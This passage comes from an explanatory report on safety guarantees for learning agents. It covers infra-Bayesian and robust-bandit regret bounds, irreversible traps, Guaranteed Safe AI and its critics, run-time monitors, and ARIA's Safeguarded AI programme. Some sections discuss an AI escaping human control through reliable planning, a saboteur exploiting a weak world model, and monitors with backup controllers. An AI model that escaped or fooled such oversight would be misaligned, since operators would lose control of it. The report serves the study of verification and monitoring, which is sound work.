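| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did exactly as well as a Bayesian with the right prior, without needing a prior on the question that mattered. The Bayesian with a badly wrong prior kept pulling the trapped arm. With Thompson sampling, which acts on a theory drawn at random from the posterior, that agent did little better and had a catastrophe rate of 0.645.

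The regret figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. A Bayesian agent that knew which arm gave more reward would then avoid the trapped arm whenever the probability of a risky world was above about 4%, because each pull gains 0.4 in a safe world and loses an extra 10 on average in a risky one. The infra-Bayesian agent's large advantage is therefore over a Bayesian agent whose prior gave a risky world a 1% probability when the true probability was 99%. A Bayesian agent with a 50% prior would probably have been cautious too.

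The agent's rate of 0.04 also exceeds a 1% limit on harm. The trapped arm gives a reward more often, so the agent has to pull the arms to learn which to avoid, and some of those pulls end in catastrophe. Maximin maximizes the worst-case expected reward, but it doesn't aim to keep the probability of harm below a stated level.

When most worlds are safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution greatly increases its regret. In the median run it pulled the worse arm about 99 times out of 100, for a regret of 39.6. The Bayesian with the correct prior lost almost nothing in a typical run. Its average regret would be around 10, a quarter of the infra-Bayesian agent's, even counting the rare risky world, where it might lose up to 960. An owner might still prefer the infra-Bayesian agent if a catastrophe is worse than the 1,000 assigned to it in the experiment. But the agent can't learn to be less cautious,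 because a union has no weights for safe pulls to shift, and 100 pulls without a catastrophe are quite possible in a risky world.

Aryal and colleagues say their program is limited to finite outcomes, non-negative a-measures and small sets of hypotheses. Continuous states, large hypothesis classes, neural networks and decisions over several steps remain open problems. All their test problems consist of single, repeated choices, so they don't yet test the update rule on multi-step plans like the one in the two-stage urn. They add that their regret bounds, though better than those of classical agents, still grow in proportion to the number of steps, so the bounds alone don't show that the agent eventually does as well as one that knows the truth.

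## What do infra-Bayesian learning theorems prove, and is it safety?

Kosoy and her co-authors have proved better regret bounds than Aryal and colleagues for a family of problems called robust bandits. The regret grows like the square root of the number of rounds, so the average regret per round tends to zero, even though the learner never has a full model of its environment. The learner can still cause a great deal of harm while it is learning.

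### The robust bandit

In a bandit problem, the choice of arm in one round doesn't change the options in the next. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, defined a version in which each hypothesis assigns a credal set of outcome distributions to each arm. She first called it the imprecise bandit, and later papers call it the robust bandit. It works as follows:

1. Before the first round, an adversary picks a hypothesis $h^*$ from a class the learner knows. The learner doesn't know which one it picked.
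2. In each round, the learner picks an arm $x$.
3. The adversary picks any distribution in the credal set $h^*(x)$. Its choice may depend on the whole history, including the arm the learner has just picked.
4. Chance draws an outcome $y$ from that distribution. The learner sees $y$ and earns a reward $r(x,y)$, calculated by a rule it knows.

The adversary needn't be a real opponent. It stands for whatever nobody can model.

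The guaranteed value of an arm is the lower expectation of its reward. Write $V^*$ for the highest guaranteed value of any arm under $h^*$. Regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R_T = T\,V^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t, y_t)\right].$$

Regret is measured against an agent that knows the true hypothesis but not what the adversary will do within it. Regret can be negative if the adversary is less harmful than it could be.

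In one of Kosoy's examples, a city sets its traffic lights each day to keep the total waiting time at red lights low. One road runs from the homes to the beach, another from the homes to the cinema, and a third crosses both. A hypothesis fixes the expected number of trips on the third road and the expected total of leisure trips, but not how residents divide their leisure trips between the beach and the cinema. That division may depend on the weather, the films or the lights themselves. The guaranteed value of any setting of the lights is its value under the worst division, in which every leisure driver goes through the crossing with the longer average wait.

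An ordinary stochastic bandit model doesn't fit this city because the division of trips has no fixed distribution. Adversarial bandit methods allow for that, but with infinitely many settings they require the reward to vary regularly with the setting. It may not do so here, because drivers may change their habits abruptly when a light's duration crosses some threshold.

### From linear bandits to reinforcement learning

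Kosoy's theorem covers hypotheses that are systems of linear equations. Each outcome is a list of numbers, and the credal set contains every distribution whose mean satisfies the equations. The learner keeps a set of hypotheses that still fit the data, picks the one with the highest guaranteed value, and plays that hypothesis's best arm until the average outcome can narrow the set substantially.

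Ignoring logarithms, the regret grows like $\sqrt T$ times a factor that depends on the number of unknown parameters but not on the number of arms. Another factor is large if the solutions of the equations barely touch the edge of the set of possible outcomes, because a tiny error in the equations can then change the credal set a lot.

The restriction to equations matters for the pump because "at most 0.1% of runs end in a rupture" is an inequality. Kosoy found that simple bandits whose hypotheses are inequalities on the expected reward often have poor regret bounds. If the only feedback is whether the casing ruptured, her linear hypotheses can only fix the chance of rupture exactly or leave it completely open.

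*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) allows any convex sets. It measures regret against the guaranteed value because an earlier result rules out the usual benchmark, the best fixed action in hindsight. For some robust MDPs, regret against that benchmark grows exponentially with episode length.

The forecasting method works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has an imaginary bettor with some starting wealth, and the method sets the market's forecast so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the forecast lies inside a hypothesis's set, that hypothesis's bettor neither gains nor loses. If the forecast lies outside a true hypothesis's set, its bettor profits on average. A bettor can't hold more than the total wealth, so the forecast can't stay outside a true hypothesis's set for long.

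With $N$ hypotheses, the total error, measured in squared Hellinger distance, is at most $\ln(2N/\delta)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, for any number of rounds. For three hypotheses and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 4.8. It resembles the Bayesian bound of $\ln(1/w)$, but here the true hypothesis may leave most of the world undescribed.

The market also needs a pessimistic bettor, which profits when the forecast overstates the reward. Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees that an arm's reward is at least 0.7, the true reward is 0.8, and the market keeps forecasting 0.9. The forecast is consistent with the hypothesis, so only the pessimistic bettor would correct it.

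The same framework covers episodic reinforcement learning. An "arm" is a whole policy for one episode, and the outcome is everything that happens in that episode. The learner fixes its policy before the episode starts, so it never has to update a credal set during the episode, and these theorems don't need the scales and offsets of infradistributions.

For a robust MDP with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, Appel and Kosoy prove a regret bound of about $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$ after $T$ episodes. The best earlier bound grew like $T^{2/3}$. They assume roughly that an episode's total expected reward is at most 1, so the regret can't exceed $T$, and the bound is only informative when $T$ is above $H^2S^3A$. With 10 states, 5 actions and 20 steps, that is two million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Their algorithm isn't computationally efficient.

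### An ellipsoid that grows

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give the first of these learners to run in polynomial time. They assume that the arms and the outcomes each form a ball, that the reward is linear, and that the equations have the form $Cy + Bx + d = 0$ with unknown $B$, $C$ and $d$.

If $m$ is the mean outcome of arm $x$, the equations confine the vector $(1, x, m)$ to a fixed subspace. The learner has to find out enough about this subspace. Because outcomes are noisy, it keeps an ellipsoid of the vectors it currently treats as possible and enlarges it when the data require it. Without noise, the learner could just collect directions, since each new mean outcome would reveal one inside the subspace.

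In a simple version, the learner plays one arm for a block of $n$ rounds and then averages the outcomes. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, the learner stretches the ellipsoid towards it. Each stretch more than doubles the determinant of the matrix that describes the ellipsoid, so there can be only about $\log n$ stretches. If the average lies inside, the learner has earned only about $1/\sqrt n$ per round less than it expected. For a million rounds, the best block length is 10,000. Each block that ends in a stretch can lose the reward of 10,000 rounds, and the other blocks together lose about another 10,000. The regret therefore grows like $T^{2/3}$.

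The better version can end a block early. It scores each arm by

$$U(x) = \min_{y}\,\big[\,r(x,y) + \lambda\,p(x,y)\,\big],$$

where $p(x,y)$ is small if past data make the outcome $y$ look possible for arm $x$, and large otherwise. The learner plays the arm with the highest score and stops once $p$ for the average outcome, multiplied by the number of rounds in the block, reaches 1. A very surprising average ends the block after a few rounds. Each block costs about $\lambda$, every round costs about $1/\lambda$ more, and there are only about $\log T$ blocks. Setting $\lambda = \sqrt T$ gives a regret of about $\sqrt T$. Kosoy and Pathak report that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, found this improvement when they gave it their notes.

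To choose an arm, the learner has to maximise, over arms, a minimum over outcomes. Convex duality turns the inner minimum into a maximum, leaving a single maximisation with six quadratic constraints, whatever the dimensions of the arms and outcomes. A known algorithm solves such problems in polynomial time. No learner can improve on $\sqrt T$ by more than logarithmic factors, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and have that lower bound.

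Small generalisations make the problem NP-hard:

- The outcomes form a simplex, the set of probability lists that add up to 1, instead of a ball. An engineer would naturally use a simplex for a finite list of outcomes such as "sound", "cracked" and "burst".
- The arms form a polytope, a shape with flat sides such as a cube.
- The coefficients of the outcome in the equations depend on the arm.

In all three cases, finding the best arm is NP-hard even for someone who knows the true hypothesis. Learning is at least as hard, because a planner who knows the hypothesis could simulate outcomes from it, feed them to a learner, and then pick one of the arms the learner played.

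Easy planning doesn't guarantee easy learning either. Kosoy and Pathak construct a problem in which each hypothesis corresponds to a group of $k$ people in a network, and the best arm is to name that group. This is easy for someone who knows the hypothesis. But the adversary can show the whole network in every round, which is consistent with every hypothesis whose $k$ people all know one another. The learner then has to find such a group, which is an NP-complete problem.

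These are worst-case results about families of problems that can grow without limit. But when there are only a few arms, the learner can use an efficient algorithm for adversarial bandits, so choosing among a dozen pressure settings for a pump is not computationally difficult.

### The class must contain a true partial description

All these theorems assume that $h^*$ is in the learner's class and that every distribution the adversary picks lies in the sets of $h^*$. They therefore still require realizability, but only for a partial description of the world. A full model of the traffic would need a probability for every choice the residents make, including their reactions to the lights, whereas the partial description needs only two averages to stay constant. Appel and Kosoy, like Gelb, argue that an agent in the physical world can't have a full model.

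Engineers can make realizability certain by adding a hypothesis that allows every distribution for every arm. This hypothesis is always true, but it guarantees only the lowest possible reward, so every learner has zero or negative regret against it. The strength of the theorem's guarantee therefore depends on the most precise true hypothesis in the class.

Suppose the pump's rupture chance above the rated pressure drifts between 0.2% and 0.4%. One hypothesis caps it at 0.1%, another at 0.5% and a third at 50%, so the second and third are true. If a high-pressure run pays 1 and a rupture pays −100, the 0.5% cap guarantees an average of 0.5 per run. The 50% cap guarantees only 0, which the owner gets by staying at ordinary pressure. A learner with low regret against every hypothesis must therefore average close to 0.5 or better. If the chance rises to 0.6%, only the third hypothesis is true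 and the guarantee falls to 0, although high-pressure runs still earn 0.4 on average.

The linear theorems are more fragile than this example suggests, because their hypotheses are exact equations. If the number of leisure trips grows with the city's population, the equation for the total is false and the regret bound no longer applies. Wider sets can tolerate small errors. Appel and Kosoy do this in a proof by replacing each of a finite list of hypotheses with the set of all distributions within a distance $\varepsilon$ of it. An engineer could do the same to allow for drift, but the guaranteed reward is lower for a wider set.

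### Counting the failures that low regret allows

Suppose a round earns 1 if nothing goes wrong and 0 if it ends in a total failure. The expected number of failures is then

$$T(1 - V^*) + R_T.$$

If some arm never fails, $V^*$ is 1 and the regret equals the expected number of failures. Take a regret bound of $10\sqrt T$:

| Rounds | Failures allowed | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100% |
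| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.1% |

The owner's 1% limit holds on average after a million rounds, by which time there could have been 10,000 failures. If the best arm sometimes fails, those failures are in addition to the 10,000.

A factor of 10 is also optimistic. In the simplest case, with one-dimensional arms and outcomes, the explicit bound in Kosoy and Pathak's proof exceeds the largest possible regret for more than ten billion rounds. The learner would probably do far better in practice, since such proofs use loose constants, but a safety case has to rely on the bound.

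Kosoy has a stronger result for cases where playing the arm that a wrong hypothesis recommends soon reveals that the hypothesis is wrong. When the credal sets differ by a minimum gap in the relevant places, regret grows only logarithmically in $T$. Going from 10,000 rounds to a million then increases the main term by half instead of tenfold. Relying on this result would require knowing that such a gap exists.

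Raising the penalty for failure doesn't reduce the number of failures the regret bound allows. If the penalty is 100 instead of 1, the range of rewards is 100 times as wide, and the bound grows at least in proportion. Dividing the bound by the new penalty therefore gives the same number of failures or more.

### Learning means trying the dangerous arm

Kosoy's learner and both versions of Kosoy and Pathak's are optimistic, meaning they prefer the arm that might turn out best. Kosoy and Pathak's ellipsoid begins so small that it contains no outcome for any arm. In the simple version, the learner first tries arms for which it has not yet recorded any possible outcome. The plausible set of Bengio and colleagues keeps a dangerous theory until the evidence excludes it, whereas Kosoy and Pathak's learners give a dangerous outcome little or no weight when choosing an arm until data make it look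 possible.

Replacing optimism with another exploration method wouldn't remove the danger. Suppose the class contains theory A, which gives a 0.001 chance of rupture above the rated pressure, and theory C, which gives a 0.5 chance. Suppose also that runs at ordinary pressure give no information about which theory is true. If A is true, the average reward is 0.9 for a high-pressure run and 0 for an ordinary run. A learner whose regret under A is at most 1,000 after 10,000 runs then has at most an 11% chance ($1{,}000/(0.9 \times 10{,}000)$) of staying at ordinary pressure throughout. Otherwise it makes at least one high-pressure run.

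Until that first run, the learner has seen nothing that distinguishes A from C, so it behaves the same way if C is true. Under C, it makes the run with probability at least 89%, and the casing bursts with probability at least 44%. No learner, however designed, can have both low regret under A and a small chance of rupture under C unless it gets information from somewhere else.

### Traps

In a robust bandit, if a casing bursts, the agent loses one round's reward and the next round starts afresh. In Appel and Kosoy's reinforcement learning result, a mistake can have consequences within an episode, but every episode begins in the same state, so someone has to replace the casing and undo any other damage before the next one. In 2024, Kosoy left environments with a persistent state to future work.

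The usual regret bounds fail when harm is irreversible. Suppose a plant has two valves. One keeps it running for good, earning 1 per round, and the other floods it for good, earning 0. The learner doesn't know which is which. If it opens the left valve with probability $p$, its expected regret over $T$ rounds is $(1-p)T$ if the left valve is the right choice, and $pT$ if it isn't. One of these is at least $T/2$, so no learner has regret that grows more slowly than $T$ under both hypotheses. More rounds don't help, because the learner can only find out which valve is safe by opening one, and that may flood the plant for good.

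Kosoy and Pathak show that a learner can do well without a full model of its surroundings, provided that its mistakes are recoverable. That condition is a serious limitation for AI safety, where the most concerning harms may be irreversible. They describe their result as a small step towards solving alignment.

### Ways to avoid paying for information with accidents

A trusted advisor can supply the missing information. An operator who knows which valve is safe needs to answer only once, and the learner's regret shrinks to the reward it loses by asking. The advisor must never take the fatal action but must sometimes take the action worth learning. As with Cohen and Hutter's mentor, a pump operator who never exceeds the rated pressure gives the learner no evidence against C. If A is true, the learner then forgoes 0.9 per run forever, so its regret against $V^*$ still grows in proportion to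 $T$, although it does as well as the operator.

Engineers can also change which uncertainties the learner tries to resolve. If A and C are separate hypotheses, low regret under A requires the learner to find out which is true. If the class instead contains a single hypothesis that allows any rupture chance from 0.001 to 0.5, the guaranteed value of a high-pressure run is −49, so the learner has nothing to gain by experimenting and can stay at ordinary pressure forever with no regret. This method doesn't help in the valve example if either valve could be the fatal one and the plant must open one of them. Combining the two possibilities into a single hypothesis then only lowers the benchmark used to measure regret.

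Another option is to take the losses somewhere harmless, such as a simulator or a test rig, where a thousand burst casings only cost money. Appel and Kosoy point out that this requires a sufficiently accurate simulator, and they want agents that can learn when none is available.

Finally, a verifier could remove the dangerous arms before learning starts. Engineers would check each policy against a whole set of transition models, as with robust MDPs, and let the learner explore only the policies that pass. The worst-case bound over that set would limit the harm, and the regret bound would cover only how quickly the learner finds the most rewarding of the approved policies. The learner may then lose its efficient algorithm, because Kosoy and Pathak need the arms to form a ball. A long list of safety limits could cut the ball into a shape with many flat sides, like the polytopes for which they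 prove the problem NP-hard. Removing arms also doesn't resolve the doubt between A and C, because if C is in the verifier's set, the learner never runs the pump above its rated pressure.

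## How can anyone tell whether the set of models contains the real world?

The verifier can protect the pump from theory C only because somebody wrote C down. Every worst-case bound so far depends on a similar condition. The plausible set has to contain the true theory, a robust MDP's intervals have to contain the true probabilities, and an infra-Bayesian learner needs a true partial description among its hypotheses. Conformal methods instead rely on future cases resembling the calibration cases. For a declared set of models, the coverage assumption is that the policy is at least as dangerous under some model in the set as it is in reality.

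Data can show that a set of models is too narrow. If every model in the set gives a rupture at most a 0.3% chance per run, and five of the first 100 runs end in a rupture, the engineers can discard the whole set, because the chance of that many ruptures is at most about one in 70,000 under any of its models. But a hundred safe runs can't show what will happen on the millionth run or at a pressure nobody has tried, so engineers need other reasons to believe that the set is wide enough.

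### Physics, audits, free human behaviour and wider sets

The most ambitious proposal that Dalrymple and colleagues discuss derives the set from physics. Engineers would prove that a simplified model is a sound abstraction of the detailed physics. Write $f$ for one step of the detailed physics, $a$ for the translation from detailed states to simplified ones, and $g$ for one step of the simplified model. The requirement is

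$$f ; a \preceq a ; g,$$

where the semicolon means "followed by". Anything that can happen if the physics runs for a step and the engineers then translate the result must also be possible if they translate first and then run the simplified model. The relation extends to longer runs, since $f;f;a \preceq f;a;g \preceq a;g;g$, so a proof about one step covers any number of steps.

The earlier interval MDP had three states for the casing: sound, cracked and ruptured. A casing with a hairline crack that no inspection finds counts as "sound", so the intervals for "sound" must include that casing's chance of rupture. Intervals estimated from flawless casings would probably be too narrow.

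Physics is unfinished, but Dalrymple and colleagues think current theories are accurate enough in the domains that matter. For example, quantum gravity seems irrelevant to today's AI systems. The specification would require the system to stay within those domains. The main obstacle is the enormous amount of computation needed to apply the theories. They suggest building the model in layers, as scientists do when they treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms.

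When a model can't be derived from physics, human experts can audit a causal model instead, perhaps one that a language model has written as a program. Good theory has helped engineers before. Dalrymple and colleagues cite figures that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a deeper understanding of engineering later cut the rate to under 0.4% per decade. But bridge engineers could learn from many collapses, and auditors who learned from the same textbooks can share a blind spot, much as ensemble members do. Ammann expects auditing to become more important as AI systems write more of the proofs, because trust will then depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions.

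Dalrymple and colleagues would model people using nondeterminism, meaning a list of possible behaviours without probabilities. The safest list includes everything a person could do. If the pump's operator can open a bypass that bursts the casing, then in the worst case the casing bursts whatever the controller does, and the bound on the probability of a rupture is 1.

A specification can avoid this by limiting only the harm that the system adds. Ammann's example is a bound on the probability of harm relative to a system that does nothing. If the operator might open the bypass with or without the controller, the controller adds no risk. This stops working once the controller can send the operator messages. The list then includes an operator who opens the bypass after a message and leaves it shut otherwise, so the added risk is 1 again and the verifier must forbid all messages. A chatbot only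 sends messages, so it could never pass.

Engineers can also widen any set until they are confident that it contains the real world, but the owner's limit on the chance of harm restricts how far they can go. In the earlier interval MDP, the worst-case chance of harm from one high-pressure run was 0.8%. Raising the upper bound on the probability of rupture from 0.003 to 0.005 brings it to 1%, the most the owner allows.

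Engineers can sometimes make the coverage assumption easier to satisfy by changing the plant. If they put the pump behind a blast wall, the set of models can allow the casing to burst on every run and still give a low worst-case bound on injuries. The assumption is then about the wall, which is probably much easier to model than old steel under pressure.

### Does safety in an open world require perfect knowledge?

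*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the agenda, collects the main objections, including one from the machine learning researcher Tom Dietterich. He argues that nobody can prove safety in an open world because the proof "relies on perfect epistemic uncertainty quantification", which is impossible. An open world can produce situations that nobody has listed, and no method can recognise all of them.

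The defence is that a bound needs a model that is true but not necessarily exact. A model that says only that the temperature stays below 50 degrees can be true without predicting the temperature, so Dietterich's requirement of a "perfect" model is too strict. However, that claim covers every source of heat, including any that nobody has thought of. Engineers can list the energy sources in a sealed test cell and calculate a cap on the temperature. They can't do this on a public road, so Dietterich's objection is still strong there.

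*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts a limit of this kind. The approach suits domains with solid science and little chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains. It doesn't suit chatbots, or problems that depend on what particular individuals do, unless their differences average out over large numbers. A reader asked how anyone could build a sound over-approximation of human psychology. A model that allows every possible reaction is sound, but as the bypass example shows, it can rule out any system that talks to people.

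### Can anyone model systems this complicated?

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* is the fullest case against the agenda. Engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars, but their proof covered faults in the program, not the landing itself. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the failure risk in Mars missions, about half of which have failed. He also points out that self-driving cars have no guarantee against crashes, despite heavy investment and real use of formal methods.

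In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library, objects that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. He would rather ask directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't.

The dispute is clearest over dangerous DNA. Dickson argues that precisely predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating a whole human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The defence proposes a narrower test. A model would check every pairing of a protein that the virus encodes with a protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether it could let the virus into a cell. If no pair could, the virus can't infect anyone. The test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but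 that wouldn't make it unsafe.

This is a good reply to the claim that only a complete simulation would be enough, but the test is still very hard. Hatfield-Dodds, criticising an earlier proposal for provably safe DNA synthesis, says that such proofs need quantum chemistry and that scientists don't know what about 40% of human RNA does. The test also covers only one route to harm. Dickson mentions that someone could use gene-editing tools to insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA, which a check on how viruses enter cells would miss.

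Simplified models can work well in practice. The defence cites a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned entirely in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, but a rough substitute with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. The substitute has no certified limit on its error, however. That matters little when a mistake loses one point, but a worst-case bound requires such a limit.

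Dickson also objects that a correct model is useless without measurements of the starting conditions. Scientists at Google have mapped about a millionth of a human brain, which took 1,400 terabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would need 1.4 billion terabytes. One reply is that only a deterministic model needs complete data. For the pump, if an inspection finds every flaw longer than a millimetre, the set can include every casing whose flaws are all shorter. This works when small initial differences stay small. In a chaotic system where errors double at each step, an error grows about a millionfold in 20 steps, and a set that allows for it soon includes almost everything.

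Dickson also asks how a buyer can know that a proof describes their machine and not one without its defects. The defence suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. These could show that a certificate applies to the pump controller's code, but not that it applies to the steel in its casing.

### If an AI can plan reliably, does an adequate model exist?

Dalrymple and colleagues first respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model by proposing to build uncertainty into the model. This helps with the theories the engineers have listed, but a set of models can't represent uncertainty about mechanisms that every model in it leaves out.

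They also say that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, which is a fair answer to anyone who would rely on testing. A world model states those beliefs explicitly, so they are easier to challenge, though no more likely to be true.

Their most interesting reply starts from the most worrying scenarios, in which an AI escapes human control by reliably carrying out complicated plans. An AI could do this only if it could predict the world well, so it should be possible to build sufficiently accurate world models.

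However, a planner can succeed with a much weaker model than a verifier needs. For example, a saboteur needs to know only one pressure that bursts the casing, while a verifier needs an upper bound on the risk at every pressure the controller may use. The saboteur can also watch the gauge and adjust, which makes up for errors in prediction.

The planner's model may also be unreadable. It could be spread across the weights of a neural network, and Hatfield-Dodds says that verification tools can't usefully handle even a small network of a few billion parameters. The verifier could ask the AI to write its model down, but then the evidence would come from the AI being checked. For this reason, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls for people to write the world models with help from narrow AI systems, and to be able to audit the result.

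Timing is another difficulty, because the argument implies only that good models will be possible by the time dangerous planners exist, and the verifier needs them earlier. Dickson expects AI to give major help with modelling only once it is superintelligent, which would be too late. The defence cites fast progress in automated proof, with success on one benchmark rising from 26% to 63% in a year. But Dickson already accepts that AI will help with proofs, and his doubts are about models and specifications.

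The argument covers only harm that requires planning. A controller that misjudges the strength of the steel can burst the casing by accident, even if nobody has an accurate model of the pump. So the argument gives some reason to expect good models in domains where an AI plans well, but no reason to think a particular verifier's set contains the real world.

### Small model errors over many steps

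Dalrymple and colleagues use a simple allowance for model error. If the chance of model error is at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a verified policy has at least a $(1-\epsilon)^n$ chance of staying safe for $n$ steps. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, that bound is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000.

| Chance of model error per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 90% | 37% | Under 0.01% |
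| 0.0001 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.00001 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A controller that acts once a second takes 1,000 steps in about 17 minutes. The real chance of staying safe may be much higher than the proof guarantees, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm, but the proof doesn't cover what happens after the model goes wrong.

The formula also depends on how errors at different steps are related. It holds if the chance of an error at each step is at most $\epsilon$ given that the model has been right so far. If engineers know only that each step has a 0.001 chance of error overall, every run of 1,000 steps might contain exactly one error, so the chance of a run without errors could be zero. If instead the model is either wrong at every step or right at every step, that chance is 99.9%. Engineers therefore need to know what could cause the errors as well as how often they occur.

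For 99% assurance over 1,000 steps, $\epsilon$ must be about 0.00001. By the earlier rule for trials without a failure, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 steps without a wrong prediction, under the conditions of real use. Engineers must also be able to recognise a wrong prediction, which is difficult if the model predicts only probabilities.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time and switching it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. Verifying a short period is easier, but repeated approvals don't reduce the total risk by themselves. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, each ten-step period has 99% assurance, but the assurance over 100 periods is back to 37%. Renewals help only if the engineers check between periods whether the model is still right.

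The defence describes a design called black-box simplex, which makes better use of short checks by pairing an advanced controller with a simple backup. The verifier only has to check that the advanced controller keeps the system in states from which the backup can recover. Suppose the casing holds up to 16 bar, the pressure can rise by at most 1.5 bar per second, and the backup stops any rise within two seconds. The backup can recover from any pressure up to 13 bar. If the controllers take turns of one second, the advanced controller may act whenever the pressure is at or below 11.5 bar, and the backup takes over above that.

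The check covers only the next second, but the casing is safe as long as those three facts remain true. The engineers don't need to model the advanced controller or anything it learns. But if the casing weakens to 15 bar, the proof no longer holds, even though the pressure gauge readings still look normal.

### What a run-time monitor can catch

A run-time monitor compares what happens with what the model allows, and hands control to a backup when the two disagree. Monitoring is useful even when a system has a guarantee, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and the monitor tests whether it is.

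How quickly it can do so depends on the assumption. If the model caps the rise in pressure at 1.5 bar per second, a single reliable reading of 2 would refute it. Assumptions about rare events take longer to refute. Suppose the set allows at most 1% of runs to crack a casing, and the true rate across a fleet of pumps is 5%. A monitor could start a score at 1, then multiply it by 5 after each crack and by 0.96 after each run without one. Each factor is the outcome's probability at a 5% crack rate divided by its probability at a 1% rate. By Ville's inequality, if the true rate were 1% or lower, the score would have at most about a 1% chance of ever reaching 100.

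At the true rate of 5%, the score takes about 110 runs on average to reach 100. By then five or six casings have cracked. If half of all cracked casings burst, as in the earlier example, two or three have burst before the alarm. A lower threshold would raise the alarm sooner but cause more false alarms.

Like Cao and Bansal's filter, a monitor has nothing to react to if a casing behaves normally until it bursts. It also can't test the model's predictions about conditions the system hasn't met, and a verifier needs those predictions to approve a new policy.

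An alarm that the model is wrong is useful only if the system can then do something safe. Dalrymple and colleagues note that switching off a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving would be dangerous, so the car needs a trustworthy backup. The backup must be safe in the real world even though the model is wrong, so if engineers verified it with the same model, they need to know which parts of the model still hold.

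### Assurance for learned world models

Calibrated planners like those of Kim and colleagues and Nath and colleagues put margins around a learned model's errors, but the margins hold only for cases like the calibration data. Zou (2026) explains in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that a safety case also needs operating assumptions, uncertainty bounds and safety constraints. Learned models predict well, but these other elements are often not part of the model, so an engineer can't simply inspect it to find the conditions under which it stops being valid.

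Zou also stresses the difference between predicting what usually happens and predicting what would happen after a deliberate change. Suppose operators slow the pump whenever it vibrates. In their records, vibrating pumps rarely burst, so a model that learned only this pattern would predict that vibration is harmless. A new controller that relied on the model and kept a vibrating pump at full speed could burst the casing. More records from the same operators would make the model more confident that vibration is harmless.

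In a June 2026 post, Zou, a researcher at the University of York, announced an approach called structural causal world models, which is meant to represent causes and assumptions explicitly. The post describes the problem and leaves the method for a later post.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was to be the largest test of these ideas. Its original 2024 plan was to show that frontier AI could work in business-critical and safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, with a verified "gatekeeper" between the AI and the world.

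ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that the agency has since cancelled the programme's planned strand of machine-learning research, because general AI models were improving so fast that they would probably gain the required abilities anyway. The agency moved the £18 million meant for that work to tools for modelling and proof. Ammann later replaced David Dalrymple as programme director, and he became a technical adviser.

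ARIA also dropped its planned second call for projects on physical systems, though the existing projects continue. The web page of Ammann's programme lists eight new cybersecurity projects, which share £22 million and range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. A team from the earlier phase has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built a library of mathematical models of their processes.

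The new focus on software makes the coverage assumption easier to justify. Engineers have an exact description of a program's code, so they face fewer unknowns than with a pump or a virus. Ammann also cites an American defence programme in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. ARIA says it made the change because of the pace of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence, but Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds also see software as the area where formal methods work.

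Progress on imprecise models is harder to find. Ammann's May 2026 thesis lists moving from probabilistic to imprecise probabilistic models as one way to extend the range of systems engineers can verify. It presents this as an aim, and neither the thesis nor the programme's page describes a finished system verified against a set of distributions. The thesis also leaves open whether ARIA will fund another round of applications in 2027, the programme's last year.
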